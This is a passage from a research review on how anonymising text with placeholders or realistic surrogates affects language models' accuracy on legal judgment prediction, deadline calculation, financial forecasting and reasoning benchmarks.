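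This score penalises a program only for masking text that the students left unmasked. If the students masked the date on which a right expired, a program that also masks it loses no points, although a reader can no longer tell whether the right had expired. A program can therefore get a perfect score even if the remaining text is not enough to answer a legal question.

### Predicting the outcome from labelled facts

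The earliest relevant test is in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019), which used about 11,500 cases from the same court. Models read the facts of a case and predicted whether the court had found a violation of human rights. The researchers then replaced every name, place and other entity that their detector recognised with a placeholder for its type, so that "Kharkiv" became LOCATION, and trained and tested the models again. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

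| Model | Original facts | Typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting model | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| BiGRU-Att (reads the facts as one long text) | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| HAN (reads fact by fact) | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| HIER-BERT (reads fact by fact, using BERT) | 82.0 | 80.1 |

The first three models lost less than a point. HIER-BERT lost 1.9 points, about twice the variation between its training runs. Chalkidis and colleagues did not want the models to rely on nationality, gender or age, so they regard this loss as a sign of bias. They suggest HIER-BERT had adapted too closely to the names and places in its training cases.

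These results suggest that predicting a violation depends mainly on what happened, such as police officers beating a detainee, and hardly at all on where it happened or to whom. However, the researchers used placeholders rather than surrogates and also altered the training cases, so the results have the same limits as the clinical training experiments.

### Summaries, names and similarity

Madaan and colleagues tested realistic surrogates, using the infilling method described earlier. They trained a summarising model on altered legal documents from the LexAbSumm collection and tested it on unaltered ones, as might happen if a court shared only disguised text with a developer. The model scored 40.5 on ROUGE-1 after training on the originals, 39.2 after training on surrogates and 38.9 after training on masked text. The 95% intervals for these scores overlap widely, so the test does not show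 that surrogates beat masking. The researchers note that summaries often leave out the sensitive details anyway.

The choice between surrogates and masking mattered more for models trained to work out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. On clinical notes, these models scored 0.706 with the original text, 0.617 with surrogates and 0.506 with masked text, although the masked result varied a lot between runs. The test did not include legal text, but following "the applicant" and "Mr Doe" through a judgment requires the same skill.

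In the name-finding test by Maier and colleagues, surrogates disturbed judgments far more when a mark from any one detector was enough to replace a word than when eight detectors had to agree. But replacing every word that any detector marks protects people better. A similar combination of 13 detectors found 99.6% of the words that name people, though it also marked 15% of ordinary words and still left a name in 47 of the 1,268 judgments. A combination of three detectors chosen to spare ordinary words marked only 0.4% of them but found just half of the identifying words. A court that wants strong protection therefore has to accept damage to the rest of the text, whichever surrogates it uses.

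*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) used the same judgments to test whether a program could improve the instructions it gives to an anonymising model. The program started with a one-line instruction, tried variations of it on a small set of examples and kept those that scored well. With the open model Qwen3-30B, the share of sensitive details hidden rose from 36.2% to 92.3%. The similarity in meaning between the original and altered judgments also rose slightly, from 54.0 to 56.2.

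Like BERTScore, this similarity score is a weak test, because it barely changed when the model hid more than twice as many details. For medical exam questions, Loiseau and colleagues measured whether a model could still choose the right diagnosis. The improved instruction reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 45.9%, perhaps partly because it also told the model to change the writing style. They did not run a comparable test with legal questions.

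In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) tried to stop a model from memorising identifiers. BERT learns by guessing hidden words, so they hid only words that were not identifying. On 15,496 sentences from judgments, the resulting model leaked fewer identifying words than one trained normally and was more accurate than one trained with added noise. Accuracy was measured on guessing hidden words, not on a legal task.

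They also define identifiers differently from the benchmark, counting any word that appears in only one sentence as an indirect identifier. This rule covers 60% of the distinct words and probably includes many rare legal terms.

### Legal reasoning is almost untested

Similarly, the law section of the 2025 survey by Deußer and colleagues describes tools for texts such as Californian parole transcripts and international arbitration documents, along with research on re-identification, but barely addresses whether the output can still be used for legal work. None of the eleven benchmarks in the 2026 experiment by Deußer and colleagues is devoted to law. CIPHER's questions about police reports come closest to legal question answering, but they mostly require a model to find and count records.

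No study described here tests contract review with surrogates. A test would need questions like which party must give notice, by when, and what happens if it doesn't.

Existing research on legal reasoning offers a way to test surrogates. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes changing one fact at a time and checking whether a model's conclusion changes when the fact is legally relevant and stays the same when it is not. A good surrogate should change only legally irrelevant facts, so the conclusion should stay the same. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) alters facts about the parties in real judicial documents to see whether a model stays neutral. The same approach could show whether replacing a man's name with a woman's, or a local name with a foreign one, affects the model's verdict.

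*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) replaces the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and checks whether the model still picks the same statement of what that case decided. This tests whether a model depends on a famous case name, but software that disguises a client's file would normally need to replace the client's name and leave the names of cited cases unchanged.

### A claim with 28 days to spare

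Legal reasoning needs its own tests partly because it can depend on time limits. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about time, includes a task in which a model must decide whether the period for filing a lawsuit has expired.

Suppose a supplier broke a contract on 1 March 2015 and the customer sued on 1 February 2021, five years and eleven months later. The time limit for suing is six years, so the customer had 28 days left. The table shows what happens when software changes the dates in two ways.

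| Version | Breach | Claim filed | Time between | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 March 2015 | 1 February 2021 | 5 years, 11 months | In time |
| Both dates 100 days later | 9 June 2015 | 12 May 2021 | 5 years, 11 months | In time |
| Breach 40 days earlier, claim 20 days later | 20 January 2015 | 21 February 2021 | 6 years, 1 month | Too late |

Moving both dates by the same amount preserves the answer. Moving them separately can reverse it, and the altered document gives no sign that anything is wrong. If the software moves each date by a random amount of up to S days in either direction, and the claimant has m days to spare, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly

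(2S − m)² / 8S².

With S = 100 and m = 28, that is about 37%.

Even the uniform shift can lead to a wrong answer if the law changes. Suppose a new statute cuts the limit to four years for breaches on or after 1 May 2015. The real breach happened before that date, so the customer still has six years. The shifted breach, on 9 June 2015, falls under the new rule, so the claim looks almost two years late. The interval is correct, but the software shifted only the dates of the events, not the date of the statute. Pilán and colleagues' guidelines would produce the same mismatch, because they tell annotators to mask dates in a person's life but not the year in which a law was passed. Shifting the statute's date as well would not help much if the model already knows the real one.

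Shifting dates can also change whether a short deadline is met, because calendar months differ in length. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes the UK rule that a three-month period "beginning with" a date ends three calendar months later, less one day. Someone dismissed on 10 January 2023 would have until 9 April, so a claim on 10 April would be a day late (ignoring any extension for conciliation). If both dates move 60 days later, the dismissal falls on 11 March, the deadline on 10 June and the claim on 9 June, so the late claim appears to be in time.

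Shifting dates can change whether a claim is on time under German law, because deadlines depend on weekdays. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the deadline calculation skips the day of the event and, if the period ends on a non-working day, moves the deadline to a working day. A claim filed on Monday can therefore be on time when the period ended on Saturday. If shifting the dates turns that Saturday into a Wednesday, the same claim falls on Friday and is two days late. Shifting by a multiple of seven days keeps the weekdays, but it can still move a deadline onto or off a public holiday.

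A safer approach is to calculate the deadline from the real dates before disguising them. *Time as Structure* uses an ordinary program for the arithmetic, which returns "indeterminate" when it cannot find a single clear date to count from. A law firm could run such a program on its own computers and tell the outside model only that the claim was filed 28 days before the limit expired, so the model would not need real or false dates to answer the deadline question.

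## What happens to financial predictions when names and figures are hidden or swapped?

Finance researchers hide names and figures mainly because a language model might recognise the company and already know what happened to it next. Privacy matters little here because they mostly work with public documents, such as news headlines and transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its latest results with analysts. Their experiments are still relevant to a hospital or law firm because they alter text in similar ways and then compare the model's judgement with real events. On calls held after the model's training data ended, hiding names and figures weakened forecasts of credit downgrades by about a fifth. Forecasts from short headlines barely changed.

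### Forecasts that may be memories

The usual way to test whether a language model could make money by reading the news is a backtest. Researchers give the model old news, ask for a forecast and compare it with what share prices then did. But a model trained in 2024 already has information about how shares moved between 2018 and 2020, as Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*. This causes look-ahead bias, which makes the model seem better at forecasting than it is.

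Telling the model to ignore later events does not help. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, and told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after October 2023, when its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time, though that period can include only a few quarters.

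The bias also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. An analyst in 2007 might have called an article about the housing market optimistic, but a model that has read about the 2008 crash may call the same article negative. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew the future. It usually would when judging risk or tone, but not when copying a figure out of a report.

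Hiding the company's name is an easy remedy, but it makes a poor result hard to interpret. If a model forecasts badly from the altered text, it may have no forecasting skill, or the researcher may have removed information it needed.

### When the company's name gets in the way

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the company's name in each headline with "Blahblahblah". They also replaced up to 20 related products and services found in a Google database, such as "Xbox" for Microsoft, but left figures and other companies' names unchanged. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then judged whether each headline was good or bad news for the share price, and a hypothetical fund bought or sold the shares for one day based on that judgment.

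A known name can mislead the model in two ways. For example, a headline saying that Google will publish its third-quarter 2019 results tomorrow is neither good nor bad news. A model that remembers the poor results may call it bad, which is look-ahead bias. A model that knows only that Google generally did well in 2019 may call it good, which Glasserman and Lin call the distraction effect. Look-ahead bias should raise the fund's returns, whereas distraction can raise or lower them.

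The table shows the fund's average daily return in hundredths of a percent, before trading costs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if hiding the name had no effect.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Company hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of companies | 2015 to September 2021, within training | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Large companies only | 2015 to September 2021, within training | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
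| Wide range of companies | October 2021 to 2022, after training | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Large companies only | October 2021 to 2022, after training | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Within the training period, the fund earned more when the name was hidden. Look-ahead bias could only have raised returns from the original headlines, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction lowered returns more than the model's memory raised them. After the training period, the results point in opposite directions, and neither difference is statistically clear.

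One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan, another drug company, for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad news for the target's shares when the headline included Allergan's name, but good news when it didn't. The shares rose 6% immediately, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The negative answer may have come from training data about the collapse, even though the question was about the next day.

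Glasserman and Lin also blame overconfidence. In the wider set of headlines, the loss averaged 2.42% when the model was wrong about the original and neutral about the altered version, compared with 0.97% in the reverse case. But the first case made up 1.7% of the headlines and the second about 20%, so the larger losses cannot by themselves explain why hiding the name improved results. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

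### Removing every clue to the firm

A headline without the company's name can still give the company away. Engelberg and colleagues therefore proposed a more thorough method in 2025, called entity neutering, which rewrites the text as well as masking it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, who tested the method, describe its steps:

1. A language model replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders.
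2. A second model tries to guess the company and the date.
3. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable wording.
4. The second model guesses again. If it still succeeds, the process restarts with stricter instructions, for at most three rounds.

Engelberg and colleagues applied this method to more than 500,000 news articles. When the guessing model could not identify the company in an article, the tone a model found in the original and rewritten versions agreed more than 90% of the time. Both versions of these articles also predicted share returns about equally well. The researchers read the remaining difference as an upper limit on look-ahead bias.

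The drop in a model's score after rewriting is an upper limit on its memory bias if the rewriting removes all of that bias. Suppose memory adds 5 points to the score and rewriting also destroys 3 points' worth of useful information. The score then drops by 8 points, so the limit is correct but too high. If the model still recognises many of the companies and keeps 4 of its 5 points of bias, the score drops by only 1 + 3 = 4 points, which is less than the true bias, so the limit fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still name some companies after this kind of rewriting. The limit can also fail if the original names distracted the model, because removing a distraction improves the score on the rewritten text and makes the drop smaller.

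### What anonymisation does to a score

Wu and colleagues argue that a company's identity is often part of a sentence's meaning. News that a retailer close to bankruptcy will lay off 10,000 employees suggests deeper trouble, but investors may see the same layoffs at a very profitable technology company as disciplined management. After anonymisation, both announcements become "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so the model has to interpret them the same way.

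Their mathematical model describes what this does to a score, such as a language model's estimate of the risk that a company's credit rating will fall. Let R be the score from the raw text and A the score from the anonymised text. Both are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. Then

A = ρR + u.

The first term is the part of the original judgement that remains. The second, u, is an error specific to each document. It is uncorrelated with R and has variance 1 − ρ².

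Wu and colleagues then assume that the real outcome Y depends on the raw score alone:

Y = μ + βR + ε,

where μ is a constant, ε is everything the raw score cannot foresee, and A adds nothing that R lacks. The slope β is the change in the outcome for each standard deviation of the raw score. A forecaster who has only the anonymised score gets a slope of ρβ, and the share of the outcome's variance that the score explains is multiplied by ρ².

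Suppose ρ is 0.8, and a company whose raw score is one standard deviation higher is 10 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. A one-standard-deviation difference in the anonymised score then corresponds to a difference of only 8 points. If the raw score explained 10% of the variance in downgrades, the anonymised score explains 6.4%. The error u, which does not help predict downgrades, makes up 36% of the anonymised score's variance.

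The model can also be tested by putting both scores into one regression, where the anonymised score should get a coefficient of zero. If names often distracted the language model, the anonymised score would contain useful information that the raw score lacks, and its coefficient would be positive.

### Earnings calls from after the training data ended

Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. They had GPT-4o mini read each call and estimate the probability that S&P, a credit-rating agency, would downgrade the company within twelve months. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have memorized the outcomes.

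It read three versions of each call: the raw transcript, the entity-neutered text, and a version in which spaCy, a free detector, had replaced every detail it found with a numbered placeholder. The detector marked 19% of the text. In an Apple call, it turned "today" into DATE_1 and the annual report into a "DATE_2 report", while entity neutering turned the SEC, the US financial regulator, into "the regulatory body". Disguising Apple didn't require hiding any of these details, so some of the damage probably comes from marking too much.

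All three scores predicted downgrades, but the raw score predicted them best. A company whose raw score was one standard deviation higher was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. The increase was 4.7 points for the placeholder version and 4.9 for entity neutering, which is 23% and 20% smaller. In regressions with both raw and anonymised scores, the raw score's effect did not shrink, and the anonymised scores got coefficients of −1.2 and −0.7 points, neither distinguishable from zero. This fits the assumption that the anonymised text contained nothing useful that the raw text lacked.

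The mathematical model predicts a somewhat smaller loss than Wu and colleagues measured. The correlation between raw and anonymised scores was 0.907, which implies a slope of about 5.5 points, compared with the measured 4.7 and 4.9. These differences are smaller than the statistical error in either estimate.

They repeated the test on other tasks and with two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The table compares the raw text with the placeholder version. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the outcome per standard deviation of the score.

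| Outcome | Text | Language model | Raw | Placeholders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit downgrade | Earnings calls | GPT-4o mini | 6.1 | 4.7 | 23% |
| Credit downgrade | Earnings calls | GPT-4o | 5.8 | 4.9 | 16% |
| Credit downgrade | Earnings calls | o3-mini | 7.0 | 4.6 | 34% |
| Share return on announcement | Earnings calls | GPT-4o mini | 2.49 | 2.33 | 6% |
| Share return on announcement | News headlines | GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.43 | 2% |

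The loss in performance varied much more between tasks than between the two anonymisation methods. Performance on headlines barely fell, although the detector marked 38% of their text. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference between tasks. One possible reason is that a headline reporting a fall in profits is bad news for any company, while judging whether a company can repay its debts depends on how large the debts are and who owes them.

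When the raw and anonymised scores were used together to predict share returns after earnings calls, the anonymised score kept a positive coefficient of 0.78 points, compared with 1.82 for the raw score. So the assumption that anonymised text adds nothing does not hold on every task. Identifying details in the raw text may have distracted the model, but chance variation in the scores could also explain the result, since two noisy scores of the same call usually predict better than one.

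The raw score also did better in regressions that used both scores to predict share-price volatility, capital spending, sales growth or growth in value added. The anonymised score still helped predict the last three.

### Bias or lost information?

Forecasts from raw and anonymised text still differ for calls made after the model's training period, when it has no outcomes to remember, so look-ahead bias doesn't fully explain the difference. A researcher who anonymised older calls and saw the forecasts get worse could easily conclude that anonymising had removed a bias when it had only removed information.

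Wu and colleagues also looked for the bias directly. For calls before the cutoff, they assume that the language model's score includes a fraction γ of ε, the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. If b is the normal slope and σ² the variance of ε, the slope for older calls becomes

(b + γσ²) / (1 + γ²σ²).

When the scores and the outcome are rescaled to a variance of 1, a slope of b = 0.3 gives σ² = 0.91. If the model remembers a fifth of the unforeseeable part of the outcome, the slope rises from 0.30 to about 0.47. Even modest memory should therefore make old forecasts look noticeably better than new ones.

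The researchers found no such improvement in calls from November 2022 to October 2023. The slopes for those calls were 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than for later calls, but none of the differences was significant. Because some of the twelve-month outcomes fell after the training data ended, the researchers repeated the test with a three-month horizon and again found no improvement.

The absence of an effect does not rule out a role for memory. The statistical error on the raw score's difference is about 1.6 points, so the data are also compatible with memory adding up to about 2.7 points to a slope of 6.1. Downgrades may also be less memorable than share prices. The same test was uninformative for share returns because the slope was significantly lower before the cutoff, which the mathematical model does not allow. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relation between tone and returns probably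 changed over time.

Other researchers did find the bias. The conference slides *Discussion* (2026) summarise a test that scored each text for how far the model might be drawing on later knowledge. When that score was one standard deviation higher, the link between the model's reading of stock news and the shares' later returns was about 32% stronger. For forecasts of capital spending from earnings calls, it was 12% stronger. The effect was not significant for texts from after the training data ended.

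Look-ahead bias exists in some financial tasks, but anonymisation also removes useful information. The difference between results on the original and anonymised text reflects both effects. It can serve as an upper limit on bias only where the model cannot recognise companies from the anonymised text and is not distracted by the names in the original. The evidence for distraction comes mainly from GPT-3.5 reading headlines. Newer models did slightly better with the names left in when reading headlines published after their training cutoff.

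Researchers who only want to remove the bias can leave the text unchanged. They can use models trained only on documents from before a given date, or test only on events after the training cutoff, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend. Li and colleagues propose FinCAD, which suppresses a model's memory of past outcomes as the model writes its answer, without retraining. None of these methods would protect a hospital's patients, because their real names would still reach the model.

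### Numbers and names carried the signal

To learn which details mattered, Wu and colleagues restored one kind of detail at a time and kept placeholders for the rest. "Numbers" included dates, percentages and amounts of money, and "agents" included people, companies and nationalities. The second column of the table shows how closely the score matched the score from the raw text, and the third shows the score's slope for predicting downgrades, in percentage points.

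| Details left in the text | Correlation with raw score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| All (raw text) | 1.000 | 6.1 |
| Numbers only | 0.946 | 5.8 |
| Agents only | 0.932 | 5.8 |
| Others only (such as products, events and laws) | 0.914 | 5.1 |
| Places only | 0.916 | 4.9 |
| None | 0.907 | 4.7 |

Restoring numbers alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 lost points, and so did restoring agents alone. Together these recoveries exceed the loss, so the information in numbers and agents must overlap. A company's name may give the model a fair idea of its size and debts, and the figures may make the name unnecessary. Numbers and agents are also much more common in the calls than the other two kinds of detail, so restoring them restores more text. The details can't be ranked precisely from the slopes alone, because each slope has a statistical error of about one point.

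Leaving in the company's name helps partly because the model has information about the company that the call doesn't mention. Using that information is legitimate if it dates from before the call. In the layoff example, the model can interpret the announcement only if it has information about what kind of company is making it.

### Evidence that vanished and evidence read differently

Wu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini to explain its predictions. For each call, the model scored ten factors that S&P uses in its ratings, such as liquidity, competitive position and country risk, and copied out the passage that best supported each score. Each factor with a score and a quotation counted as one reason. The researchers removed names, numbers and placeholders from the quotations, then compared the reasons from the raw and anonymised versions.

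The number of reasons fell by less than 4%, from 18,985 to 18,245 with placeholders and 18,293 with entity neutering. But reasons about country risk fell by 46% with placeholders, as one would expect when a label replaces every country name. For competitive position, the number of reasons fell slightly, but only about a third kept the same supporting passage.

The model also usually read the same passage more pessimistically when placeholders hid the details, with its scores for liquidity, capital structure and two other financial factors rising by three to four points out of 100. When Wu and colleagues used both readings to predict downgrades, only the one made with the real details helped.

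They call the first effect evidence displacement and the second interpretive distortion. To divide the loss between the two effects, they built two intermediate scores. One used the passages from the anonymised version but kept the original reading of any passage that both versions shared. The other kept the original passages but used the anonymised reading of the shared ones. The loss attributed to each effect depends on which change is made first, so they calculated it in both orders and averaged the results, a method known as Shapley decomposition.

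Displacement accounted for about 41% of the loss and distortion for about 59%, and the split was almost the same for placeholders and entity neutering. These shares are probably imprecise because the total loss is small. The average of the ten factor scores explained 22.6% of the variation in downgrades with the raw text and 21.8% with placeholders, including what the control variables explained. The split also assumes that the model based its scores on the passages it quoted, which may not always be true.

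Checking whether the important sentences are still in a disguised text can miss distortion. In the layoff example, the sentence remains and a model can quote it correctly, but the information that made it good or bad news is gone.

### Measuring the damage in each document

The *anonymisation gap* estimates how much each document suffered, without any knowledge of what happened later. A researcher calculates it in three steps:

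1. Ask the model to score the raw and anonymised versions of every document, limit extreme values and rescale both sets of scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets.
3. For each document, calculate Gap = |A/ρ − R|.

Dividing by ρ corrects for the average weakening, so the gap contains only the error specific to each document. Suppose ρ is 0.9, and the raw text produces risk scores of 1.5 for the struggling retailer and −0.5 for the technology company. Their anonymised announcements are identical, so both get 0.45. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.5, which is 1.0 too low for the retailer and 1.0 too high for the technology company, so both documents have a gap of 1.0.

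Under the model's assumptions, the anonymised score has a slope of β / [ρ(1 + g²)] for documents with a gap of g, so a gap of 1 halves the slope compared with a gap of 0. In the downgrade data, with ρ at 0.90, each extra standard deviation of the gap reduced the slope by about 37% for placeholders and 24% for entity neutering. The same pattern appeared in the share-return forecasts.

Calculating the gap assumes that the raw score is correct, but for documents from before the training cutoff, a large gap could mean that anonymisation stopped the model from recalling the outcome. The calculation also requires a model to read the original text. A hospital that cannot send its letters to an outside service could calculate the gap with a model on its own computers, but the result might not apply to the outside model.

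### Swapping real names between companies

Almost all of this evidence concerns placeholders, paraphrase or a nonsense word. The closest financial test of realistic substitutes is *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025), which exchanged real names between documents. It used the prepared presentations from 35 earnings calls by information companies in early 2018. Greve and Sablica replaced the companies' own names, web addresses and executives with placeholders, split the presentations into 1,819 passages and grouped passages with similar meanings. They then paired passages from different companies within a group and exchanged some of the organisation and product names.

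On average, the program swapped 36 pairs, about 4% of the passages, before it ran out of suitable pairs. After the swaps, Gemini 2.5 Flash could name the company in 60% of those passages, down from 93%, and GPT-4o could name it in 56%, down from 89%.

Greve and Sablica measured usefulness by how well the new passages fitted a statistical description of the original ones, based on vectors that represent their meaning. The measure covers the whole collection, so it stays close to its maximum of 1 when the program changes only a few percent of the passages. Like other similarity scores, it does not show whether a sentence is still true. They did not test whether a model could still make forecasts from the swapped text.

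One example pairs Synopsys with Cadence, a rival seller of chip-design software. In the original, a company called iC-Haus had chosen a Synopsys program, IC Validator. In the swapped version, Xilinx, a large chip company, had chosen "Cache Coherent Interconnect for Accelerators", an open industry standard and not a Synopsys product. The sentence is fluent, and only a reader who knows the industry would notice the mistake. A model judging Synopsys's prospects might give the company too much credit for winning such a large customer.

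In another pair, the program swapped names between IBM and the games company Activision Blizzard. It replaced the name of IBM's consulting division with "King", an Activision studio, so King appeared to have earned $4.2 billion in a quarter. Both language models still recognised both companies, so the swap made the text inaccurate without hiding either company's identity.

The placeholder results apply to surrogates only by inference. If a layoff announcement names only FIRM_1, the model lacks context about the company. If the surrogate is the name of a real, thriving company, the model gets the wrong context and may confidently interpret a retailer's collapse as good management. An invented name that matches no real company should behave more like a placeholder. Because so much of the signal was in the numbers, surrogate figures close to the original amounts could work better than placeholders,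 but Wu and colleagues did not test them. Filling the gaps in CIPHER's consumer complaints with surrogates lowered most scores, for reasons that remain unclear.

The loss from hiding names may also be smaller in private records. A language model knows a great deal about Apple and nothing about an ordinary patient, so replacing "Martha Keller" with "Helen Vogt" takes away no background knowledge. Replacing the names of her employer, her town or the hospital that treated her might, because a model may know something about them.

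## Which details cannot be swapped without changing the answer?

Whether a detail can be swapped safely depends on the question. A surrogate is harmless when the question uses the original detail only to tell one person or thing from another. It can change the answer when the question depends on something the original implies, such as whether a person is over an age limit or whether a company can pay its debts. Hiding company names weakened forecasts of credit downgrades but barely affected forecasts from headlines.

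### A test for harmless swaps

The following test is this reference's own formulation. Let x be a text together with a question about it, and let a(x) be the correct answer. Let s be the swap, which replaces each original with its surrogate wherever it appears. The swap is harmless for that question when

a(s(x)) = s(a(x)).

If the correct answer to the disguised question matches the correct answer to the original question with the same replacements made in it, a program can put the original details back and give the user the true answer.

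The discharge letter about Martha Keller passes the test for some questions and fails it for others. If someone asks which doctor sent her home, the true answer is Brandt and the disguised letter gives Kern. Kern is the surrogate for Brandt, so the swap is harmless. But suppose a clinic offers a vaccine to patients aged 70 or over, and someone asks whether Keller qualifies. At 71 she does, but the disguised patient is 69 and doesn't. Applying the swap to the true answer, "yes", leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't match the "no" from the disguised letter, and that "no" contains no surrogate that a program could change back.

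When an answer is calculated, the swap also has to account for values that the text doesn't state. If a program multiplies every amount of money in the text by 1.2, a bank balance of $1,234 becomes $1,480.80 and a rent of $1,000 becomes $1,200. The difference is $280.80, and dividing by 1.2 gives the true $234. But if the question is whether the balance exceeds a fixed fee of $1,300 that isn't in the text, the program doesn't scale the fee, and the answer changes from no to yes.

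*LGMT* (2026) tests logical reasoning using a special case of the same idea. It replaces a constant, such as the name of an object, with a new one throughout the premises and the question. The verdict on whether the conclusion follows should stay the same. The new constant must be "fresh", meaning it doesn't already appear in the text. Otherwise the swap would merge two different things, the error earlier described as a collision.

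Even if a swap passes this test, which concerns the correct answer, a model may get the original question right and the disguised one wrong, although both are equally answerable. Several experiments isolate this effect by changing only names or numbers.

### Labels

A witness's surname usually matters only because it shows which statements are about the same person. The court needs to know that the person who saw the accident also called the ambulance, and any surname will show this if the software uses it consistently. But if two witnesses who contradict each other both become "Weiss", a model may conclude that a single, unreliable witness gave both accounts. Covering the names with black bars would at least leave open whether they belonged to the same person.

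Consistent new names can also lower a model's score. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama whose characters often insult each other politely. The models had to choose what a speaker really meant, what a listener privately concluded, or whether a remark was polite.

The researchers then replaced the characters' names, aliases and any titles containing names, using two different sets of invented names. They kept the dialogue, ranks and family relationships. They used two language models to check that the meaning had not changed, and removed 17 questions that depended on a name or still had problems, which left 508. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

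| Model | Original names | First new set | Second new set | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.07 | 58.27 | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.36 | 52.95 | −3.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 56.69 | 59.84 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22 | 32.09 | 32.87 | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 63.39 | 64.17 | 63.98 | +0.69 |

Qwen3.8-Max's score fell by the equivalent of about 50 questions, although the dialogue was unchanged. One likely reason is that the drama is famous. A model that has read about its characters can use their names to recall the plot, and the new names prevent this. Kang and colleagues did not test that explanation, but if it is right, renaming an unknown patient should do less harm. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for this test, so the losses may differ when it is on.

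The small model's result suggests that training can reduce a model's dependence on names. Kang and colleagues had trained it on expert explanations of scenes from the same drama, with the original names, and its score held steady when the names changed.

The choice of surrogates also mattered. DeepSeek's two scores on renamed text differ by about three points, or 16 questions, so testing a single set of new names can give a misleading estimate of how much renaming lowers the score.

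### Values

Changing ages, doses, dates or amounts can change the answer because the model often has to compare them with a limit or use them in a calculation. A false value is harder to notice than a gap because the model can still give a complete answer. If a label replaces a child's weight, a model asked for a dose should request the weight. If the software changes the weight from 12 kg to 21 kg, the model can calculate a dose that is far too high. Shifting two dates by different amounts can make a legal claim filed on time look late.

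Careful rules can keep the replacement values consistent with one another. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) provides such rules for 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles. If a text reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, a group of players must contain at least two people, and new numbers must stay near the old ones to avoid implausible values, such as a lifespan of 800 years. A program then looks for numbers that satisfy all the rules.

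The work took about two hours per document, even though a language model wrote the first draft, so a hospital could not do this by hand for every letter. The rules also apply only within the document. Replacing Keller's age of 71 with 69 would break none of them but would change whether she qualifies for the vaccine.

A model may also do worse with new values even when the question can still be answered. The best-known evidence is GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who made 50 versions of each of 100 school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and they concluded that the models could not really reason.

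Later work weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

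Those results don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because 100 original problems are too few to rule out a small loss. All 20 models were also fairly small, open, and from before 2026. Given the finding about larger numbers, surrogate amounts should have about as many digits as the originals. Replacing $48 with $7,310 makes a calculation harder even if the method is the same.

Tighidet and colleagues found a more consistent loss of performance on longer texts and newer models. They asked 12 questions about each Wikipedia introduction, then replaced the names, numbers and dates in ten ways and asked again. They recalculated any correct answer that depended on the replaced details, so a model that reasoned only from the text should have done equally well.

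All nine models did worse on the questions of this kind that required calculation, reasoning about dates or other inference, losing between 6.5 and 8.1 points. When the correct answer stayed the same after the swap, the change ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models showed a significant loss.

The accuracy of the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% over all questions, so its share of wrong answers rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Letting GPT-OSS-20B reason at greater length did not close its gap between original and altered texts. The gap grew from 3.1 to about 4.4 points, a change within the range of chance.

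Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers on reasoning questions were real answers repeated from memory despite the altered text, so a user could not find most of the errors by looking for familiar facts. Tighidet and colleagues did not establish what caused the rest.

Their results probably overstate the harm of replacing names in an ordinary letter, because Wikipedia's subjects are famous and the researchers deliberately invented names that exist nowhere, such as "Velanthor". A common surname like Vogt is much less strange. However, in the one model they checked, they found no clear link between how often names appeared in the training data and how much replacing them hurt.

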